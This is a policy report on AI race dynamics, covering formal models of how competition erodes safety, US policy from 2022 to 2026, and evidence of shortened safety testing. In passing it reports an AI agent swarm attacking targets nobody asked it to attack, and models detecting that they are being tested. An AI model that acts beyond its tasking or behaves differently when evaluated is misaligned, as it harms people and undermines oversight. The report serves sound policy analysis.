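# Does the AI race make a country safer? Competition for frontier AI leadership, national safety and adoption policy

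## What is the AI race, and what does national safety mean here?

The AI race is the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians who use the term usually mean a contest between the United States and China, and many treat its outcome as a matter of national security. Critics reply that the contest itself makes AI more dangerous, even for the leading country. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "race", "lead" and "security" each have several meanings.

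The competitors are racing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. (People also use "frontier AI" for the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.) *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. A company makes a general-purpose model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

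### Two races

In one race, developers of frontier AI compete for customers, staff and investors. Most of the leading developers are American, so this race is largely within the United States. The other is between the United States and China, and it involves armed forces, chip factories and power grids as well as AI companies.

The two races are easy to confuse because both involve the same models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said the industry should slow down. Those three companies build most of the frontier models that the United States is using in its race with China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

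Competition between American AI companies is different from competition between the United States and China. If Anthropic held back a finished model for three months of extra testing, OpenAI might win some of its customers, but the American position against China would hardly change, since OpenAI is also American. If every American developer held back for three months, none would lose customers to another American firm, but Chinese developers would have up to three months to catch up. So the need to stay ahead of China is a serious objection to a delay by all American developers, but a weak one to a delay by a single company.

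Public argument tends to skip this step. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way". David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, said instead that the companies' leaders set the pace and could slow down whenever they liked. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, argued for both industry self-regulation and international rules, and warned that without cooperation from Beijing "we risk running the same race with China".

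In both races, the fear of falling behind can change how quickly and carefully everyone develops or deploys AI. These effects are called race dynamics, and they can increase or reduce risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute. He says Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety because a careful developer can also succeed commercially.

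The competitors disagree about what they are competing for. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished the two main views in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Amodei sees the race with China as a matter of security, above all of keeping advanced AI out of authoritarian hands. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta see it primarily as an economic race.

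### Three kinds of lead

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another. Analysts usually measure it by how many months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. For example, in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The American lead on this one technique was therefore about four months.

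That is a lead in model capability. A country can also lead in computing power, meaning the advanced chips it has and the data centers and electricity to run them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips are available to run them. A model is software, so its owner can run as many copies as the chips allow. A country with the second-best model and five times the chips might get more routine work done than the country with the best model. The extra copies would not help with a task that only the best model can do, such as finding a flaw that every other model misses.

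The third kind of lead is in adoption, which means putting AI to use in armed forces, government agencies, infrastructure and firms, as distinct from inventing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call successful adoption a determining factor in national strength. American officials have been less sure of their position in this area. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House declared the United States the global leader in data center construction, hardware performance and models, but did not claim a lead in adoption. It described "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organizations, as the bottleneck, and told defense and intelligence officials to keep comparing their own use of AI with that of rival countries.

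Adoption is also the hardest of the three to measure. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are a poor guide to whether an army or a power company has integrated AI into anything important.

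A country can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another, so a claim to "lead in AI" is unclear unless it names the measure. Arbel and Tokson add that some leads last longer than others. Ideas about how to build models spread quickly through published papers, staff who change employers, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Advantages that rest on factories and manufacturing know-how have lasted for decades in some industries.

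### What national safety covers

In this report, national safety means a country's protection from hostile states, from criminals and terrorists, and from accidents or loss of control involving AI, including the country's own AI. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

The division comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who name rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as the threats that AI poses to national security. This report makes one change, grouping ordinary accidents with loss of control, much as Bengio and colleagues treat unreliable systems and loss of control as two sorts of malfunction. The grouping seems right here because an air-defense unit that trusts a faulty system is in trouble whether the system has escaped control or is simply wrong. Bengio and colleagues also discuss "systemic" risks, such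 as the effect of AI on jobs, which matter but fall outside national safety in this sense.

In everyday politics, "national security" tends to mean the first part. House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted by Superville and Tang, said that losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat". In the same remarks, he asked for "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away". That concern belongs to the third part, and a policy that protects the American edge may not address it.

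An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and change it. The White House sees "geostrategic value" in such models because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and it wants those standards to be American. If companies abroad build on an American model instead of a Chinese one, the United States gains influence and China loses some, which helps with the first part of national safety.

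Publishing a model's weights can also hurt the second part. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for users who ask for help with a cyberattack and cut them off, but it cannot do so once they have their own copies. Anyone who has the weights can also train out the model's safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) recognized that publishing weights can do a great deal for innovation but also creates "substantial security risks", including the removal of safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight AI makes it easier for malicious actors to develop weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure.

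Which effect is larger depends on how capable the model is. A weak model gives a terrorist little more help than a search engine would. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is more dangerous, and nobody can recall the model once it is released.

Officials sometimes openly trade off the first part of national safety against the third. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, in remarks that Arbel and Tokson quote, said that "speed wins" in military AI and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. Whether or not Hegseth is right, he is making a judgment about which part of national safety is in more danger.

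### The race in US policy, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, gave mainly military reasons, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decision-making, and commit human rights abuses. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment, to keep China from making the chips itself. At a briefing the following week, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials also tied the controls to a broader goal that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had set out in September, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

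A year later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the order with the passage on model weights. It required AI companies to do basic safety reporting and directed agencies to study how AI might endanger critical infrastructure or help someone build a biological weapon. It also ordered trials of AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software. The Biden administration evidently thought it could keep a lead over China while requiring American developers to report on safety.

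The Trump administration did see a race. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", told officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and gave them 180 days to write a plan.

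The White House released its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. In the plan's opening, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, so America must win this race as it won the space race. On that basis, it called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centers, wider adoption at home, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter chip controls on adversaries.

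The plan contains more about safety than its title suggests. The White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed research on this problem and government tests of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. It did not propose a general duty on developers to prove a model safe before release.

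In June 2026 the administration moved some way toward oversight. It issued an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, though they may decline (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The same month, the government banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It had to rely on export-control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

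Then the companies themselves asked for a slower race. Stanciuc reports that in July, 1,134 employees of AI labs urged the government in a letter to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. On September 12 Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's view had changed because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI agreed publicly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

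Trump replied the next day, at the golf resort in Ireland, that "whoever wins AI wins". By September 14 he was calling the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown. Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading firms wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. The suspicion is reasonable to raise, since these firms do stand to gain from some kinds of rules, but the danger they describe could still be real.

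### Two theses

The Trump administration and others who believe AI leadership makes a country safer argue that AI will shape military and economic power so deeply that a country that falls behind will have to accept terms set by whoever is ahead. They conclude that the United States should continue to have the world's most capable systems and put them to use quickly. They welcome sensible guardrails but argue that rules that made the country lose its lead would leave Americans less safe.

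Arbel and Tokson, and others who think racing erodes safety, answer that this race has no finish line and that rivals soon copy whatever the leader discovers, so being first brings only a small, temporary advantage. They see greater harm in hurrying, which reduces testing, gives machines too much authority, and can frighten a rival into doing something drastic. On this view, the United States should aim to lead in AI that is safe and reliable as well as powerful, and should weigh rules for AI as it weighs rules for medicines or cars.

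These positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having. Trump also said "we can put guardrails" on the same day as his "whoever wins" remark. Amodei asks the industry to slow down, but only as much as the United States can without letting China catch up.

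## Why would competition lead a developer to take less care?

A developer that causes a disaster will probably suffer from it too, so it has a reason to be careful whether or not it has rivals. Anyone who thinks racing is dangerous has to explain how rivals could weaken that reason. The simplest explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI and worked out how careful each would be.

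### A race in one formula

Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

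A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it minds the rival's win. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The word "enmity" is slightly misleading, because a team can mind losing without hating its rivals. A company has low enmity if it expects the runner-up to make good profits, while a government that expects the winner to take everything has enmity close to 1.

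Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader picks a safety level, s. The follower can still win, but only by making up the whole lead in skipped precautions, so its own safety level has to be slightly below s − lead. It has two options:

- If it overtakes, it wins and its AI works with a probability of almost s − lead, so that is what overtaking is worth.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − enmity. That is worth s × (1 − enmity).

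The follower stays behind as long as the second number is at least as large as the first. A line of algebra turns this condition into s × enmity ≤ lead. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to rush past is:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. The leading developer would like to be safer, since it gains nothing from a disaster, but it would lose the race if it took any more care.

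Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. The formula gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer that nearly 30 percent chance of success to the leader's victory, from which it would gain nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the follower can't get ahead even by dropping every precaution.

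| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

This formula reflects both sides of the dispute over the AI race. People who want the United States to stay well ahead focus on the lead, because a country with a long lead can be careful without falling behind. Critics of racing focus on enmity. A longer lead and greater enmity can also cancel out. If a policy increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but made the rival more desperate, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

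A team's behavior depends on the enmity it perceives, meaning how much worse off it believes it would be if a rival won. If Arbel and Tokson are right that being first gains little, then losing does little harm and teams have little real reason to take less care. But a team that wrongly believes the race is winner-take-all will take less care anyway.

A follower that narrows the gap without closing it makes things worse for itself as well as for the leader. At enmity 0.5, a follower that is 0.2 behind can expect a payoff of 0.2, while one that is 0.8 behind can expect 0.5, because the leader is much safer when its lead is larger.

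Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across all possible leads. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1. If both capabilities are public, their formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is five-sixths, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If there are two teams and neither knows any capability, even its own, the risk falls to one half. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, but teams that know each other's capabilities also know when a small sacrifice of safety would decide the race.

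The risk also depends on how much a team gains by skipping precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the more capable team usually wins, and the two-team risk drops from 67 percent to about 10 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested steering research toward methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

In this simple model, the team with the higher score always wins, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race has a single finish line. Later researchers have changed each of these assumptions, which alters some of the conclusions.

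### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

Research involves luck, so a team that is slightly ahead might still lose. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled a race between two states where better performance raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of this link "decisiveness". When decisiveness is extremely high, the better performer is certain to win and the lead-over-enmity formula applies again. When it is low, skipping a test barely raises a state's chance of winning, so both states keep their precautions.

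They see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because by 1942 the United States was also at war and would have hurried anyway.

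Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the idea that information is dangerous. Rivals who learn about each other can both relax if they find they are far apart, but both cut corners if they find they are close. The harm outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive.

The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that buildup. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he made it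 urgent after the launch, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

In another version of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's experiments cause disasters too. The states then take even less care, since neither can make the world safe through its own precautions alone. That version is probably closer to AI development, where several developers run powerful models at once.

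### A capable rival that is behind

The formula implies that a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper, found an exception by giving the racers the option to wait. In their model, two states gradually learn about a new technology. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and keep learning.

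A state that is behind must deploy at the limit of its knowledge to have any chance of winning now. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands well. In one example, deploying at the limit carries an 11 percent risk of disaster each time, compared with 1 percent for the better-understood version. So when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. The leader may also hurry, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

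A state that is very far behind isn't tempted to cut corners, because doing so wouldn't win it the race. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which runners at the back give up, while those just behind the front may decide that cheating is their only hope. People may behave this way too, since in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), fear of falling behind was one of the reasons volunteers chose unsafe development.

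In Stafford and colleagues' model, a determined rival is more dangerous when it is just behind than when it is level or too far behind to compete, which counts against a strategy of keeping it just behind. They do not conclude that other countries should help the laggard catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better, since enmity is the only factor in their model that never makes a race safer when it increases.

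Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make the race more dangerous, an effect they call "risk compensation". In an example with fairly low enmity, the states hold back when deploying the most powerful available version carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. If engineers reduce that risk to 16 percent, both states deploy at every stage of the race, and the overall chance that the race ends in disaster goes up. The effect stops, and safety research lowers the overall risk, once the technology is safe enough or when enmity is so high that the states were going to deploy anyway.

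### When the danger itself holds racers back

If disaster would ruin everyone, self-interest might be enough to slow a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when this would happen between two profit-seeking firms. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment and can see what its rival is doing. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only while the best AI exceeds what that knowledge can handle.

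The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to advance AI faster than safety knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is stable but permanent pacing is not. When it is intermediate, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, pacing is stable but all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half its full speed.

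If both firms pace themselves, each gives up half its speed. Progress by both together is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to each, so each loses 0.5. A firm that slows down while the other keeps racing loses half of progress worth 2, which is 1. Joint pacing can therefore last once the disaster rate from racing reaches 0.5, and racing stops being stable above 1. At 0.9 the firms might do either. Both would be better off if they both paced themselves, but neither would benefit from slowing down alone if it expects the other to race regardless.

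In this result, "low danger" means low compared with what the firms stand to earn, because they count only their own lost profits. They could still race when the risk is one the public would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the public's losses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries and argues that self-interest could lead both to a moratorium on superintelligence.

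In this model, faster safety research and patience both help, patience because most of the danger from racing comes later. But racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances at almost full speed.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months after it happens. If that delay is six months and safety knowledge again advances at half speed, a firm that secretly abandons pacing can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Firms keep pacing despite any delay if the danger is high enough, but at intermediate levels of danger they do so only if the delay is short enough.

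Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outsiders report on their internal progress. One way is to have an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company.

That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous, but what a team can do with the information depends on how long the race lasts. In a single sprint, a team that knows a rival is close can see that cutting corners could win. In a long contest, a firm can also use the information to catch a rival that cuts corners and respond, and the expectation of being caught discourages both from doing so. Frontier AI has looked more like a long contest so far, with new models every few months, which favors openness. Someone who expects the next breakthrough to decide the race would disagree.

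### Putting months on the race

These models show the direction of each pressure, but not how long a race would take. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the length of a race between three AI labs and the probability that it leads to catastrophe. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent probability.

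The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan presents the results as an illustration, not a forecast. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable, then adjusted the reward for arriving early until the labs in the model would choose to spend that much. The model can therefore show what labs' incentives would have to be for them to race this hard, and how much a common rule would change, but it can't show that they will.

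The 69 months also depend on a near halt in capability research. They come from the rule that would maximize the labs' combined payoff, under which capability research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power and progress continues only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

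| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

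Two things make the racing labs faster than the common rule would allow. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe ruins all three labs, but each counts only its own loss, so it ignores two-thirds of the danger its speed creates.

Gan compares them by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, while a racing lab requires 8.3. (These figures measure cumulative hazard, which is almost the same as probability when the numbers are small.) Of the 8.3 points, impatience for profits accounts for 0.25, the shared hazard for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5.

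The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether it is removed before or after each lab is made to count all the danger it creates. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs are first made to count all the danger, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as though every reward for speed were three times as large.

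Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. If the assumed probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share becomes 69 percent in the first order and 20 percent in the second, an average of 44 percent, so the shared hazard matters slightly more than the contest. The calculation no longer works below a probability of about 12 percent, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would push labs beyond the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specifically about a full-speed race, which should be riskier, but a reader who finds them about right has little reason to rely on Gan's split.

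In this model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. Gan assumes, however, that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger if all the labs keep the same pace. If each extra lab does add a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

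Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also linked more competitors to less care in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected losses from reaching AGI exceed the expected gains. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

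One firm's restraint can help, but its effect is limited. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm makes a believable commitment to caution. In Gan's example, one lab almost stops its capability research, and the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power in response. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, but this reduction is only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Rivals might even speed up after a small act of restraint, if the prize is small compared with the rest of what a lab stands to lose.

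Gan also found that if each lab published its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even without the rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each discovery would also advance all the labs at once, so each lab would have to take into account all the danger it added.

As a policy, this has gaps, some of which Gan acknowledges. A lab can gain a head start by publishing late, secret research brings back the contest, and foreign rivals can read the publications too. Gan's model also covers only the danger of losing control. It leaves out criminals and terrorists who might use the published work, so it can't show whether openness is good for national safety overall.

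### Does safety always cost speed?

Most of these results depend on a trade-off between care and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have safety and capability draw on the same pool of resources. Other writers treat the trade-off as a fact. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the delay from safety testing as an "alignment tax".

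Some precautions clearly slow a developer down. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time, and the developer earns nothing from a finished model while testing delays its release.

Some kinds of safety help a developer compete. Customers don't want an AI assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files, and an army has little use for a targeting system it can't trust. If safety raised a team's score in the Armstrong model instead of lowering it, every team would choose total safety, however close the race. Amodei's "race to the top" assumes something like this, at least for precautions that customers, staff or rivals notice and reward. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most effective way to build and use a weapon may sometimes be the safest in certain respects, but they think trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying.

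Some measures barely slow developers down. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the idea that safer development has to be slower. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the expertise to regulate well if necessary. Governments can hire and train experts without taking chips or development time away from any company. However, this does little to stop a developer from skipping tests today.

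Extra resources can ease the trade-off too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when there are few enough firms, giving each firm more to spend brings AGI sooner and lowers the risk that it ends in catastrophe. When there are too many firms, the extra money raises that risk.

Slowing down can also make things less safe. In Gan's model, a dangerous AI system remains dangerous while it is in use, so a delay means more months of exposure. Delay helps only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime. When Gan set that learning to zero, slowing down from any speed made things worse, and even the common rule would not have slowed the labs.

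More safety work reduces risk less while labs are racing. When Gan raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs took the extra power from customer services and also raised the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would have been 4 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the audits in the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

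Competition probably weakens some precautions more than others. A developer whose coding assistant deletes files will hear from customers within days and has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Testing whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen takes time, and most customers would never notice if the developer skipped it. If the models of competition are right, a hard race should put the most pressure on tests like this, and could do so even while a company's total safety spending rose.

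## Have developers cut safety work when rivals pressed them?

If competition mainly weakens precautions that customers don't notice, tests for dangerous abilities are a good place to look for the effect. Testers can also report how many days they had to do the testing.

### Time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new models. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the Financial Times report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described the tests as less thorough.

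Six months is a high standard, because GPT-4 was a big step up and many later releases were smaller upgrades. Four days after the story appeared, OpenAI gave a similar explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said it could now improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it had built automated tests that could keep up, and its experts still did slower "deep dives". A short automated test might find as much as a long manual one.

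One tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of "near final" models. Testing a near-final model saves time, but the developer may then make changes that nobody has tested.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out competition as the cause. A company that can improve a model every few weeks doesn't have to release it that often, and pressure from rivals is one obvious reason to do so.

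Testers made similar complaints in July 2026, this time not only about OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, said they put up with this because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

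Other problems with testing would remain even if developers were in no hurry. Larger tests use more computing power, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

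Testers complained twice, 15 months apart, which is fairly good evidence that testing times fell. The evidence that safety suffered is weaker because it depends on the testers' judgment of what they might have missed. Much of this argument would be unnecessary if developers published when they started and finished testing each model.

Safety research can also be short of computing power for reasons other than competition. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to prevent AI from disempowering humanity. The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, according to Tech Brew. Rivals may have made OpenAI reluctant to spare the chips. But Altman, its chief executive, also admitted to the magazine that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety, so he might have underfunded the team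 even without rivals.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they will test for and what safeguards they will use. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI added a clause about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It set four conditions:

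- It must first confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

There is some logic to this. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company's refusal to explain it protects fewer people. But several companies can reason this way in turn. Once the first has dropped a safeguard, the second adds only a little risk by relaxing its own, and the third adds even less. Each may be right about how little risk it adds while the industry as a whole becomes much less careful.

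Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned about this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies. They found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. On 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They graded written commitments rather than conduct, so a company with a low score might still be careful in practice, but outsiders would have little in writing to hold it to.

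In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its framework's best-known commitment, which was to pause the development or release of a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It made the change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

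The most direct evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment comes from Anthropic, which said so itself. But Anthropic changed a promise about the future, conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and kept its existing protections.

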